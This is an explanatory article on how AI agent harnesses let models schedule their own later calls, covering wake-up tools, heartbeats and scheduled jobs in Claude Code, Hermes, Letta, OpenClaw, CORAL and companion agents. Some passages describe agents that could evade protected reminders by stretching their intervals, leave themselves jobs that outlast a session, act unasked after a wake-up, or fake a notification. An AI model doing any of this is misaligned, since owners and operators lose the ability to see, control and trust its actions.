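The developers warned about agents that run forever, but the weaker models mostly stopped too early. GPT-3.5 bought something in 86 percent of the shopping tasks, usually the wrong thing. In ALFWorld it apparently treated most games as finished when they were not. GPT-4 ended fewer runs and succeeded in more of them. A finishing command relies on the model to judge correctly that the work is done, and a step limit cannot correct a run that ends too early.

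Yang and colleagues also compared the agents with small models trained on examples of each task. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 clearly beat the trained model's 30.6 percent, even though that model had 50 steps. In WebShop, the trained model reached 22.7 percent and GPT-4 led by less than two percentage points, but the trained model had the advantage of 100 steps instead of 20.

In another version of the test, the prompt included the trained model's suggestion for the next action. The ALFWorld model often got stuck and kept suggesting the same move. GPT-4 mostly ignored the bad suggestions, and its success rate rose slightly to 51.5 percent. GPT-3.5 also disagreed with most of them but often got caught up in the repetitive advice. Its success rate fell from 7.5 to 3.0 percent, and the share of games it completed fell from 86.6 to 47.0 percent. Repetition in the prompt can thus keep a weak model from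 finishing, which is a particular danger in a loop that adds each of the model's actions to its next prompt.

*CAMEL*'s results look better but are harder to interpret. Human judges compared its solutions with single answers from GPT-3.5 on 100 tasks, and gave *CAMEL* 76.3 percent of their votes and the single answers 10.4 percent. But GPT-4 had first condensed each *CAMEL* conversation into a final solution, while the single answers came straight from the weaker model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from GPT-4's editing rather than the loop.

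None of these tests compared continuous operation with step-by-step approval, so they don't show how many mistakes an attentive user would have caught. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a study of how well agents could carry out long tasks on their own, a run could end when the agent gave up or declared the task complete, even if it had done nothing. The evaluators also ended runs in which an agent kept repeating nearly identical commands, because the model might not have stopped on its own.

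Newer models still repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (2026) compared runs with and without repeated actions, in a setup where the harness condensed the agent's history to save space. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, failed 48 percent of the runs with loops and 12 percent of the runs without them. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, the figures were 85 and 68 percent, and its looping runs took 10.5 more actions on average. The comparison doesn't prove that the loops caused the failures, since a hard task could lead to both. But repeated actions use up steps, leaving an agent with a fixed limit fewer steps for useful work.

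### What became of AutoGPT's loop

The AutoGPT project now files its original agent under "Classic". The current user guide describes the command that starts it as a legacy interface, but still documents `--continuous` and `--continuous-limit` and includes the old warning. The project's main product is now a platform where users assemble agents from ready-made blocks and run them on a server. According to the platform's README, outside sources can trigger these agents, which can also "operate continuously".

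## Letting the model choose when it is next called

AutoGPT called the model again as soon as the last command finished. This works when an agent always has something to do, but agents often have to wait, for instance for a test run on another company's servers or a colleague's reply. A model that can only request an immediate call must either keep checking, which uses a call each time, or yield and depend on someone to write to it later.

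A *wake-up tool* lets the model specify the time or event at which the harness should next call it. The model then ends its turn, and the harness keeps a timer or a condition, along with the text for the next prompt.

### Claude Code's self-paced loop

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a `/loop` command that repeats a prompt within a session. If the user gives an interval, as in `/loop 5m`, the harness repeats the prompt on that schedule, so the loop is a clock heartbeat. If the user leaves out the interval, the loop is *self-paced*, and the model picks a delay at the end of each turn. Anthropic expects the model to choose short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending.

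The model sets the delay with a tool called `ScheduleWakeup`. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, reprint the description of this tool that Claude Code sends to the model. It has five arguments:

| Argument | What the model writes | What the harness does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `delaySeconds` | The number of seconds to wait | Raises values below 60 to 60 and lowers values above 3,600 to 3,600 |
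| `reason` | One short sentence explaining the delay | Shows it to the user and logs it |
| `prompt` | The prompt for the next turn | Starts the next turn with it |
| `noop` | Whether the check found nothing new | Collapses a run of uneventful checks in the user's display |
| `stop` | True, to end the loop | Cancels the pending wake-up and ignores the other arguments |

According to the description, the model should copy the user's original `/loop` input into `prompt` word for word, so that the next turn repeats the same task. But the argument accepts any text, so a careless copy could change the task. If the user typed `/loop` without a task, the model passes a fixed placeholder, which the harness later replaces with standing instructions. By default, these are to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request (a proposed code change) and then tidy up the code, without starting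 anything new. The model may push or delete only where the conversation has already authorized it.

The loop as a whole works roughly like this:

```
the user types /loop with a task and no interval
repeat:
    run a turn with the loop's prompt
    if the model set stop to true:
        end the loop
    else if the model set a delay:
        wait between 60 and 3,600 seconds
    else if this turn was already a fallback:
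        end the loop
    else:
        wait about 20 minutes and make the next turn a fallback
```

The fallback keeps the loop running if the model forgets to schedule its next call. One missing heartbeat request could stop a MemGPT agent, but a self-paced loop stops only if the model forgets twice in a row. If the model forgot 2 percent of the time, with each omission independent of the others, a self-paced loop would get through 50 wake-ups about 98 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a MemGPT chain of that length. Each omission would lead to a wait of about 20 minutes.

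The user can end the loop by pressing Esc while it is waiting; otherwise, it expires after seven days. The model responds to user messages without waiting for the timer. If a wake-up comes due while the model is responding to a message, the harness holds the wake-up until that turn ends.

The tool's description also includes instructions on when not to set a short timer. If the model has started a command in the background, it doesn't need to check every minute, because the harness calls the model as soon as the command exits. The model should schedule a fallback call at least 20 minutes later in case the command hangs. Short waits are for outside work that the harness cannot track, such as a build on a remote server.

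### Choosing a delay for an eight-minute build

Much of the tool's description is about the cost of waking the model. Park and colleagues found that rereading the conversation at every inference call can make up as much as 73 percent of an agent's total cost. The provider charges much less for text whose stored computation is still in its prompt cache. In Claude Code, that cache expires after five minutes by default, and each new call restarts the five minutes. If the model sleeps longer than that, the provider has to process the conversation from the beginning.

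Suppose a conversation is 100,000 tokens long and a build takes exactly eight minutes from the start of the first wait. Each wake-up takes three inference calls: one to request the build's status, one to call `ScheduleWakeup` and one to end the turn. The sums below ignore output, the time the calls take and the few tokens they add. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, which the sums use, a million tokens cost $0.22 to read from the cache and $5.50 to process and write to it.

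| Delay each time | Wake-ups | Inference calls | Cached input (tokens) | Uncached input (tokens) | Input cost | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 8 | 24 | 2,400,000 | 0 | $0.53 | None |
| 240 seconds | 2 | 6 | 600,000 | 0 | $0.13 | None |
| 270 seconds | 2 | 6 | 600,000 | 0 | $0.13 | 1 minute |
| 300 seconds | 2 | 6 | 400,000 | 200,000 | $1.19 | 2 minutes |
| 480 seconds | 1 | 3 | 200,000 | 100,000 | $0.59 | None |
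| 1,200 seconds | 1 | 3 | 200,000 | 100,000 | $0.59 | 12 minutes |

After a long wait, only the first of the three calls pays the high price, because it refills the cache for the other two.

Waiting 300 seconds instead of 270 takes the same number of calls but costs nine times as much, and the result reaches the model a minute later. The description therefore includes the instruction "Don't pick 300s." Anthropic makes the same adjustment in Claude Code's scheduler. When a user sets a task to repeat every five minutes, the scheduler starts it 15 seconds early so that it runs before the cache expires.

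For a build of about eight minutes, the description recommends sleeping for about 270 seconds twice. A delay of 240 seconds looks better in the table only because the build takes exactly eight minutes. If the build ran ten seconds over, a model using 240-second delays would need a third wake-up, while one using 270-second delays would still need only two. Checking every minute costs four times as much as checking every 270 seconds, but the model finds out within a minute that the build has ended.

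The single wait of 480 seconds halves the number of calls but costs more than four times as much as two shorter waits. At these prices, one wake-up with an empty cache costs as much as nine with a full one, so a wait long enough to empty the cache is cheaper than repeated waits of 270 seconds only if it lasts more than about 40 minutes.

The description's advice to sleep for 20 to 30 minutes when idle is therefore not always the cheapest option. Over an hour, with three calls per wake-up, 13 checks at 270-second intervals would cost about $0.86 in input, and two 30-minute waits would cost $1.19. With five calls per wake-up, the frequent checks would cost more, at $1.43 compared with $1.28 for the long waits. Output and a growing conversation would also add more to the cost of frequent checks.

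Claude Code can avoid guessing how long to wait by using a tool called Monitor, which runs a script in the background and passes each line of its output to the model. A script that printed one line when the build finished would call the model again at eight minutes, without any earlier checks. Anthropic says this often responds faster and uses fewer tokens than repeating a prompt. Both would be true in the example, but Monitor would still cost more than two 270-second waits, because the cache would have expired by the time the line arrived.

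### What a closed session leaves behind

A self-paced loop can run only while Claude Code is running. Closing the terminal stops the wake-ups unless the user has moved the session into the background. If the program crashes while the session is in the background and the next wake-up comes due before it restarts, the loop ends, and a notice that the wake-up will not fire appears in the transcript.

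When a user resumes a saved session, Claude Code restores unexpired tasks that run on a fixed schedule, but it does not restore a self-paced loop until the user types `/loop` again. Background commands and monitors do not restart either. The restored conversation may still contain the model's statement that it would check again in 20 minutes, although the timer no longer exists. Neither the user nor the model can tell from that line alone whether a wake-up is still pending.

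Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved jobs that run on Anthropic's servers, so they don't depend on the user's session and can continue with the computer switched off. A schedule, a request from another program or an event on GitHub can start one. A person defines the job in advance, so the model does not choose each next call.

### Self-pacing in Hermes and Letta Code

Nous Research modelled a command in its Hermes agent on Claude Code's `/loop` and also calls the version without an interval "self-paced". But in Hermes, ordinary code computes the delay. According to Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, the harness compares the model's latest reply with the previous one, ignoring timestamps. If they match, the harness doubles the delay, starting from one minute, up to a maximum of 15. If they differ, it resets the delay to one minute.

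This requires no extra inference and doesn't rely on the model to do it, but the code has no information about the task. With the eight-minute build, Hermes would check at once and then after about 1, 3, 7 and 15 minutes, if every reply before the last were the same. The model would get the result seven minutes late, on the fifth wake-up. A model with information about how long such builds usually take could get the result sooner, with two wake-ups.

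The comparison also depends on wording. If the model wrote "still building" and next time "the build is still running", the replies would differ and the harness would keep checking every minute. Instructing the model to report the percentage completed would have the same effect. But a model that answered "no errors" each time would lengthen the waits even if the numbers behind that answer were getting worse. In each case the model influences when it is next called without naming a time, and perhaps without any indication in its output that the wording matters.

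If the model writes nothing about continuing, Claude Code's loop ends after one fallback, while Hermes's loop continues until the model writes `LOOP_COMPLETE` on a line of its own, the user stops it or another limit applies. By default, Hermes pauses the loop after 100 wake-ups, which could take less than two hours at one-minute intervals or about a day at 15-minute intervals. Hermes saves the loop with the session, so a user who resumes the session does not have to set it up again.

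Letta removed heartbeat requests in its 2025 redesign but gave its coding agent, Letta Code, a different way to arrange later turns. Feng, Xiao and Shen inspected the source code of 12 agent projects and components for *A Life of Its Own* (2026). In Letta Code, they found a tool called Wake, which stores a prompt for a future turn, along with a scheduler and a Monitor tool that reacts to work in progress. Letta Code's standing instructions for agents with file-based memory require the model to arrange a future call for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn.

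A Letta agent can also create scheduled tasks if the user asks for them in chat. Letta's *Schedules* explains that each scheduled run starts a new conversation by default, so repeated checks don't fill up the old one. The stored prompt then has to include anything the model needs from the earlier conversation that isn't in its long-term memory. A setting can make the run continue the existing conversation instead.

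For a connected computer, Letta by default stores the schedule on its servers and runs the prompt on that computer, where the agent can access the user's files. If the computer is offline, the run moves to a machine in the cloud. The task still runs on schedule, but the local files it needs may not be there. A schedule stored only on the user's computer runs only while a Letta session is open, and a one-time task more than five minutes overdue may disappear without running.

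| | Claude Code, self-paced `/loop` | Hermes, self-paced `/loop` | Letta, recurring task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the delay | The model, after each turn | The harness, by comparing replies | The model or the user, when creating the task |
| Usual range | 1 minute to 1 hour | 1 to 15 minutes | Whatever the schedule specifies |
| If the model requests nothing further | One fallback, then the loop ends | The loop continues up to its limits | The task continues |
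| After the session closes | The user has to start the loop again | The loop is available when the session resumes | A cloud task still fires, a local one waits |

### Sleeping, watching and scheduling

Developers use words like "wake-up" and "schedule" loosely, but there are three common ways to let a model choose when it is next called. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements all three for an experiment in which agents follow weeks of recorded news, market prices and social-media posts on a simulated clock.

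In the *sleep* form, the model calls a tool with a duration, and the harness returns the result after that time has passed. The model then continues in the same turn. A basic version needs very little code. Google's *wait* documents a tool that pauses for a duration such as "10s" or "1h", with a warning that it is for developers' assistants with a person present, not for agents in production. `ScheduleWakeup` has a similar effect, but its call returns at once and the turn ends, so the user can write to the agent during the wait.

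In the *watcher* form, the model writes a small program that checks for a condition and calls the model only when that condition is met. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote these programs in Python. A program could call the same tools as the agent, for instance to search the news every ten minutes for a company's name, and could pass what it found to the model. Simulated time advanced only when a program waited, so the harness ended any program that ran 200,000 lines without waiting.

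With a watcher, a program does most of the checking instead of the model. In the news example, the program might run 144 searches in a day and call the model only twice. Claude Code's Monitor works the same way, and Claude Code also calls the model when a background command exits. The harness, not the model, has to write the message that reports the event. Claude Code's instructions on helper agents forbid the model from predicting a helper's result or writing the notification itself, presumably because a model can easily produce a convincing fake.

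In the *scheduled job* form, the model adds a one-off or repeating entry to a timetable. When the entry comes due, the harness starts the model for a limited piece of work. In the experiment, each agent started with a fixed basic timetable, such as one call every six hours, and could add, edit or delete its own entries. Each entry could include a note on its purpose, so that the agent could see why it had scheduled the call.

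Several current products let models create such entries. Agents in Amp's *Right on Schedule* wake up with a saved prompt and their full history. Dust's *wake ups* gives the example of an agent that asks someone a question on Slack and schedules a later turn to check for the answer. OpenAI's documentation, which Jin and colleagues cite, covers ChatGPT tasks that run at set times or when a supported app reports an event.

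The format of the time matters more for a model than for an ordinary program. Docker's *Scheduler Tool* accepts either a delay, such as `in:10m`, or an exact date and time. The model can set a delay by estimating how long to wait, but to set an exact time it also needs to know the current time. *How to Implement a Delayed Scheduled Message Tool*, a post on Letta's forum, describes a reminder tool that takes an exact time, so the model first has to convert a phrase like "February 1st at 9am" into a standard format. An outdated clock in the prompt would put the reminder on the wrong day.

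A repeating job also differs from a sleep because, once the model has created the job, later calls come whether or not the model asks for them again. The job therefore behaves like a clock heartbeat that the model set up. If a mistake made every scheduled run create two more jobs, the number of jobs would grow exponentially. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* explains that Hermes prevents this by withholding the scheduling tool from scheduled runs.

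### Three timing rules from control theory

Control engineers faced the same timing problem long before language models. A digital controller that keeps a chemical tank at the right temperature, for example, needs a rule for when to measure the tank and adjust the heater. Each measurement uses energy and network capacity, but measuring too rarely lets the temperature drift. Heemels, Johansson and Tabuada compared ways to set this timing in a 2012 tutorial, *An introduction to event-triggered and self-triggered control*, which Jin and colleagues list as related work.

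Write *t(k)* for the time of the *k*th measurement, or here the *k*th wake-up, and *x(t)* for the state of the outside world at time *t*. The rules for the next wake-up are then:

| Rule | Next wake-up | Closest form in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | *t(k+1) = t(k) + T*, with a fixed interval *T* | Repeating scheduled job |
| Self-triggered | *t(k+1) = t(k) + d(x(t(k)))*, with a delay computed from the state at the last wake-up | Sleep tool |
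| Event-triggered | *t(k+1)* = the first time after *t(k)* at which a condition on *x(t)* holds | Watcher program |

Suppose an agent that looks after a website is called every ten minutes to check it. If the site failed at 12:01 and recovered by 12:09, it would look healthy at both 12:00 and 12:10, and the agent would miss the failure unless the site kept a record of it. If the site stayed down, the agent would notice up to ten minutes late, and five minutes late on average. On a quiet day, the agent would find nothing on nearly all of its calls.

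A self-triggered rule can avoid those calls by using information the model already has. If no changes to the site are due until the afternoon, for example, the model might choose a delay of an hour. But the delay depends only on the state at the last wake-up, so the rule misses anything unexpected that happens before the next one. If the site failed at 12:05, the model would not detect the failure until 13:00, even if it was obvious to visitors. A poor forecast can leave work undone for long periods. In one of Jin and colleagues' runs, an agent that was supposed to write a daily summary slept for three weeks.

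An event-triggered rule responds to the failure itself, so it doesn't require a forecast of when the failure will happen, but its condition must be written in advance. A watcher that looks for error codes would call the model within seconds of a crash, but would not call it if the site loaded normally and showed yesterday's prices. If the watcher itself crashed, the model would receive no calls, just as on a day with no failures. If the condition is too broad, every harmless warning in a log could trigger a call.

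Agent tools correspond closely but not exactly to these rules. A one-time scheduled job is really a self-triggered wake-up, because the model computes its time from the current state. Most watchers check at intervals, so they combine the periodic and event-triggered rules, but their checks take little compute because they do not call the model. Hermes's loop is also self-triggered, but its function *d* is a few lines of code that look only at the model's replies, whereas Claude Code leaves *d* to the model's judgement.

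Control engineers also have to make sure that a rule does not require infinitely many measurements in a short time. Claude Code's 60-second minimum similarly limits a self-paced loop to about 60 wake-ups an hour, whatever delays the model requests. The one-hour maximum limits how long a bad forecast can last before the model gets new information.

A harness can combine an event with a time limit, so that the next wake-up comes at whichever is earlier:

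*t(k+1) = min(first time the condition holds, t(k) + d)*

`ScheduleWakeup`'s description recommends this arrangement for background work, with the notification as the main signal and a wait of at least 20 minutes as a fallback. The model reacts quickly if the watcher works, and if the watcher fails, the delay is at most *d*, provided that the model then checks both the watcher and the thing it was watching.

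### Agents that wait for one another

Waiting for an event is riskier when the event is another agent's message, because the agents can end up waiting for each other. Suppose one agent writes code and another reviews it. The first has asked for a review and will run again when the review arrives. But the request was lost, or the reviewer's model misread it as a draft, so the reviewer is still waiting for a message that the code is ready. Each agent will run only after the other sends a message, so neither harness calls its model. This situation is a *deadlock*. It can also involve more than two agents, if each waits for the next and the last waits for the first.

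A deadlock, in which two agents each wait for the other, produces no error. Both agents have followed their instructions, both harnesses are working, and from outside they look like two agents waiting for a slow build. If one harness runs all the agents, it can detect the deadlock by recording which agent is waiting for which and checking for cycles. Agents from different companies that communicate by e-mail or Slack have no shared record of this kind.

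When two agents are waiting for each other, a time limit wakes them even if no message arrives, but it does not guarantee progress. Both could wake up every half hour, find no new message and go back to sleep, each entering a sensible `reason` such as "waiting for review". The operator would pay for every round. To break the cycle, at least one model has to do something different when it wakes up, such as asking the other agent what it is waiting for. A prompt that only repeats the original task may not lead it to do so.

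The time limit itself normally belongs to the harness, but O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, removes the fixed loop in which a harness would usually keep it. In his design, the model's whole output is a program, and the harness merely runs it. If the program contains a *self-call*, the harness calls the model again with whatever prompt the program has assembled, then runs the new output in the same way. O'Connor writes the rule as:

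*self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))*

Here *complete* calls the model to continue the given text, and *eval* runs the result. A model could sleep by writing a program that pauses and then calls the model again. It could also write a watcher, a program that calls the model only when a condition is met. Other harnesses offer these as separate tools, but here each takes the model a few lines of code. The model also decides how much of the conversation to keep for the next call.

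Because the program controls when the model is next called, no standard loop catches a mistake in it. O'Connor's formal description allows three outcomes after each output: the program reaches another model call, halts, or runs forever without doing either. A program waiting for a message from a deadlocked partner is effectively in the third state. There is no automatic fallback after 20 minutes unless the model has written one or a person has built one into the initial program that starts the agent.

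O'Connor tested how well models handle this kind of coordination with three small games in which one agent had to organize others: a sealed-bid auction, a chain of rephrased sentences and twenty questions. When each self-call had to return before the program continued, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 19 of 24 trials. When the agents ran independently, which required a more complex set of commands, it succeeded in 9 of 24. Those failures may not have been deadlocks, because the commands were also harder to use. The later GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24 trials with independent agents, without any training in O'Connor's language.

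## Heartbeats set by a clock

A clock heartbeat calls the model on a timer, so the model chooses only what to do with each call, whereas a wake-up tool also lets it choose when the next call comes. In newer agent software, "heartbeat" usually means this kind of timed turn, and the open-source agent OpenClaw turns it on by default.

### A heartbeat turn in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's central program, the *gateway*, runs continuously on the user's computer or on a server. It connects a language model to chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it contains a scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the scheduler keeps one recurring job for each agent that has heartbeats. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins. In simplified form, the job works like this:

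```
every 30 minutes:
    if the checklist exists but is empty,
       or it is outside active hours,
       or the agent is busy:
        skip this heartbeat
    else:
        run a turn with the heartbeat prompt + checklist as a user message
        if the reply is NO_REPLY:
            show nothing
        else:
            send the reply to the owner
```

The prompt is the same every time. It instructs the model to follow the checklist if there is one, and to reply `NO_REPLY` if nothing needs attention. The checklist is a short text that the user or the agent can edit. OpenClaw's example lists a quick look at the inboxes, a light check-in during the day if nothing else is pending, and a note of what is missing if a task is blocked.

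Otherwise, a heartbeat is an ordinary turn. The model has its usual system instructions and can call tools, so one heartbeat may take many inference calls. When heartbeats are set 30 minutes apart, each turn can last up to ten minutes by default.

The model can stay silent by writing `NO_REPLY`. If it wrote "All quiet" instead, the owner would receive that as a direct message, possibly every half hour. The model can avoid this by calling the `heartbeat_respond` tool, which has an explicit setting for whether to notify the user. The first alert that reaches an owner by the default route also explains the periodic checks, presumably because many owners never switched them on themselves.

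### Skipped heartbeats and the off switch

Users can restrict heartbeats to *active hours*. With a window from 9:00 to 22:00, the model gets up to 26 heartbeats a day instead of 48. A window that starts and ends at the same time has zero length, so a user who enters 08:00 to 08:00 to mean "all day" gets no heartbeats.

OpenClaw also skips a heartbeat that comes due while the agent is replying to someone or running a scheduled job, and waits for the next one. But if a call delivers new information, such as the result of a background command, the gateway tries again later.

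The gateway doesn't call the model if the checklist contains only blank lines or headings. But if there is no checklist at all, it still calls the model, which has to work out whether anything needs doing.

By default, each heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the prompt includes the whole conversation. OpenClaw estimates that this can take about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 in an *isolated session*, which starts without any history. At 48 heartbeats a day with one inference call each, the main session would use 4.8 million tokens a day and isolated sessions at most 240,000. A five-minute cache would expire before every heartbeat, so the input would be billed at the uncached price. At $5.50 per million tokens, as in the build example above, it would cost about $26 a day in the main session and between $0.50 and $1.30 in isolated ones. But a model in an isolated session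 can't follow up on a promise it made in conversation unless the promise is also in the checklist or the agent's memory files.

Setting the interval to `0m` turns off regular heartbeats, but the gateway can still start a turn without a user message, for example to let the model read the result of a finished background command. The gateway leaves at least 30 seconds between event-driven heartbeat turns and pauses after five within a minute. Users have to change a separate setting to turn off the turns that follow background commands.

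### How the prompt narrowed during 2026

In the first days of January 2026, the default prompt in OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, was the single word "HEARTBEAT". The model replied `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention. By January 7, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the prompt included instructions to read a checklist file called `HEARTBEAT.md`, to "consider outstanding tasks" and to check on "your human" sometimes during the day.

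The agent could edit the file, so it could leave itself instructions for later heartbeats. In February, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in a two-week security study, *Agents of Chaos*. They point out that an agent with a long job, such as setting up an e-mail account, could write the remaining steps into `HEARTBEAT.md` and work through them one heartbeat at a time.

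The agents rarely or never did this. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Technical faults may explain some of this, since scheduled tasks often failed to start. An update on February 10 fixed part of the problem, but Shapira and colleagues still did not see agents work this way without explicit instructions. Regular calls were therefore not enough to make these agents pursue long plans of their own. The study used two models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may behave differently.

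A later edition of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* kept the file but told the model to follow it strictly and added "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." The rest of the page still described the prompt as "intentionally broad" and explained its advice about outstanding tasks, although the prompt no longer contained that advice. By default, heartbeats in that edition sent no messages to any chat app, so a model could have raised the same alert every half hour without reaching anyone. The current version skips the heartbeat if it has nowhere to deliver a message.

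The current documentation calls the prompt "intentionally narrow." The prompt still includes the warning about old tasks, but it uses `NO_REPLY` instead of `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and OpenClaw now stores the checklist in a database instead of a file. OpenClaw says it included the warning because a default installation should stay quiet instead of "rehashing stale conversation context."

The older wording could cause trouble because in a main-session heartbeat the model sees every request in the conversation so far. If the user asked for a restaurant booking on Monday and then booked by phone themselves, the transcript still contains an unfulfilled request. A model that looks for outstanding tasks could find it 48 times a day. The new sentence is only an instruction not to act on such requests, whereas an isolated session removes them from the prompt.

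OpenClaw also took recurring checks out of the heartbeat. For a while, `HEARTBEAT.md` could list tasks with their own intervals, such as e-mail every 30 minutes and the calendar every two hours, and the gateway added only the tasks that were due to the prompt. The current version converts each of these tasks into a separate scheduled job. OpenClaw's more recent *Automations* page lists the heartbeat documentation as "Heartbeat migration" and describes it as a guide to moving periodic monitoring into editable jobs. OpenClaw may therefore be replacing the special heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs.

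### Hermes: a heartbeat inside one conversation

Hermes has no heartbeat until the user sets one with `/heartbeat`. Each conversation can have one, at an interval of at least a minute. The heartbeat always runs in that conversation, so the model can see what "it" refers to in an instruction as brief as "check whether it finished yet".

OpenClaw and Hermes handle a busy agent differently. Suppose a heartbeat with a 30-minute interval comes due at 10:00, but the agent is working until 10:05. OpenClaw skips the heartbeat, and the next one comes at 10:30. Hermes starts it soon after 10:05, when the agent is idle, and counts the next 30 minutes from then. If the agent stays busy for several intervals, the missed heartbeats merge into one. A waiting user message always goes first.

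In a chat app, the model can end a heartbeat turn with a silence marker so the user sees nothing. The inserted prompt also tells the model to reply briefly and stop if nothing important has changed. Nous Research calls this a guard against invented work. OpenClaw's narrower prompt addresses the same problem, but the risk is smaller here because the user has already named the task.

The user can pause, resume and clear the heartbeat with commands. In Nous Research's example, Hermes checks every 15 minutes whether a set of automated tests has finished. After Hermes reports the result, the heartbeat is no longer needed, but it continues until the user clears it or leaves the conversation. By contrast, the model can end Hermes's `/loop` by writing `LOOP_COMPLETE`.

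Nous Research offers separate scheduled tasks for jobs that don't need the conversation. One type runs a script at set times and sends the output to the user without calling a model. This is enough for checks with a fixed rule, such as whether a disk is nearly full.

### CORAL: a heartbeat that agents can reset

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, let agents change their own heartbeats. Their system sets one or more agents to work for hours on an open-ended problem, such as making a piece of code run in fewer steps. An agent edits its solution, submits it to a grader and receives a score. Left alone, it may keep making tiny adjustments to a poor idea, or forget to write down what it has learned. Heartbeats interrupt it with one of three reminders:

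| Heartbeat | When it comes by default | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | After each of the agent's submissions | A note on what worked, what didn't and why |
| Consolidate | After every ten submissions by all agents together | A summary of the shared notes |
| Pivot | After five submissions in a row without improvement | A fundamentally different approach |

These triggers count submissions, although the design also allows triggers based on time. Suppose an agent's first three submissions improve its score and the next five do not. It receives the reflection prompt eight times, and the eighth comes with the prompt to pivot. Because the agent decides when to submit, it also affects when its heartbeats come. An agent that worked for two hours without submitting would trigger none of the three heartbeats itself, even though it might need them most.

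In CORAL, a manager program checks for new submissions every five seconds. When a heartbeat is due, the manager interrupts the agent without waiting for it to become idle, saves the session and resumes it with a prompt that contains the latest score and the reminder.

An agent can use a command to change how often a heartbeat comes, add a new one with a prompt it writes itself, or remove one. For example, it could ask to reflect after every third submission instead of every one. It can't delete the reflect and consolidate heartbeats, which Qu and colleagues protect so that every agent records at least some of what it learns. But if nothing caps the interval, an agent could mostly avoid these heartbeats by setting them to come after every thousandth submission. The pivot heartbeat isn't protected, so an agent stuck on a bad idea could delete the prompt to try another.

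The agents did not always follow the reminders. By default, they received a reflection prompt, an instruction to write a note, after every submission. But they created only about one new note or reusable procedure for every 20 submissions on the standard tasks, compared with more than one for every two on the two hardest problems. They may have added to existing notes instead, but the heartbeat guaranteed only that the prompt was sent.

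On one of the hard problems, four CORAL agents cut a program's running time to 1,103 processor cycles, from the previous record of 1,363. It is unclear how much the heartbeats contributed, because no experiment removed only them. When Qu and colleagues stopped a single agent from writing notes and procedures, its result on the same problem worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. The notes were therefore useful, but the agent might have written some of them without reminders.

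### Companion agents: a menu at each pulse

Companion agents play the part of a friend or partner, so their developers often give them something to do while the user is away. Feng and colleagues compared the code of such agents with that of work assistants. In one companion, called pulse, a timer triggers each heartbeat, and the prompt then has the model choose between exploration, creation, outreach and rest.

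The harness saves a short record of each heartbeat, even when the model does nothing, and includes it in later heartbeat prompts along with the time since the user last wrote. After a quiet afternoon, the prompt may contain several entries about the model having rested, which the model could use to tell the user about its day.

An add-on called dylan-heartbeat calls the model when the user hasn't written for a set time. The model has to write `NO_ACTION` to stay silent, and the add-on normally sends any other output to the user's phone without further checks. In Miru, another companion, the model can only propose a message, and the program checks whether the user has recently been active before sending it. A third, Psycheros, has an optional mode in which a small model runs in the background and can propose waking the main model, though the program applies further conditions before doing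 so. One model's output can therefore lead to a call to another, which doesn't happen with a simple timer or a wake-up tool.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the code gives the model an occasion to act, and the model determines what to do with it. They did not run these programs, but they did interview ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One interviewee had once mentioned a school she regretted not attending. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website without being asked. She knew the wake-up was programmed, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment."

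Her distinction partly matches how the software works. A timer started the turn, and nobody had told the model to look up the school. But the subject came from her, through the conversation history or the agent's memory, so the prompt both allowed the choice and shaped it.

### Scheduled jobs that outlast a silent reply

An OpenClaw agent can also schedule its own turns. OpenClaw gives the model a tool for adding one-time and repeating jobs, for which it can set the time and prompt. The current heartbeat prompt includes an instruction to use this tool for recurring tasks. For example, if the model finds an evening flight in the user's calendar during the 9:00 heartbeat, it could add a one-time job to check for delays at 15:00 and a repeating job to check the calendar every morning at 7:00.

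OpenClaw stores jobs in a database, so they survive a restart, but it runs them from the gateway and can't start them while the gateway is off. It deletes a one-time job after the job succeeds and keeps running a repeating job until it is removed. Some scheduled runs have a limited permission, which OpenClaw calls "self-cleanup", that lets them look up and remove their own job.

| Design | What the clock or counter fixes | What the model can alter |
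|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw heartbeat | A turn every 30 minutes with a standard prompt | The checklist for later heartbeats |
| OpenClaw scheduled job | A turn at the stored time with the stored prompt | The time and prompt, when it creates or edits the job |
| Hermes `/heartbeat` | A turn at the user's interval, once the agent is idle | Its actions and reply within the turn |
| CORAL | A reminder after a set number of submissions | The interval and prompt, but it can't delete two of the reminders |
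| pulse | A turn at each heartbeat with a menu of activities | The activity, and part of what later prompts contain |

Silence under any of the timers in the table ends only the current turn, unlike leaving out a heartbeat request in MemGPT. An OpenClaw agent that replied `NO_REPLY` every time for a week would still get 336 heartbeats, and its owner might not notice any of them. OpenClaw's web interface hides these exchanges from the chat history, although the saved transcript can still contain them.

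OpenClaw's rules appear to leave the model one indirect way to stop its own heartbeats. The model can replace the checklist through `heartbeat_respond`, and the gateway skips the heartbeat whenever a checklist exists but is effectively empty. If the model finished its last item and left only the heading "Heartbeat checklist", it would receive no more regular heartbeats, perhaps without intending it. The scheduler would keep running, but the model could not add a new item until a user message, another job or a background event led to another call.

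## What experiments show when models set their own timing

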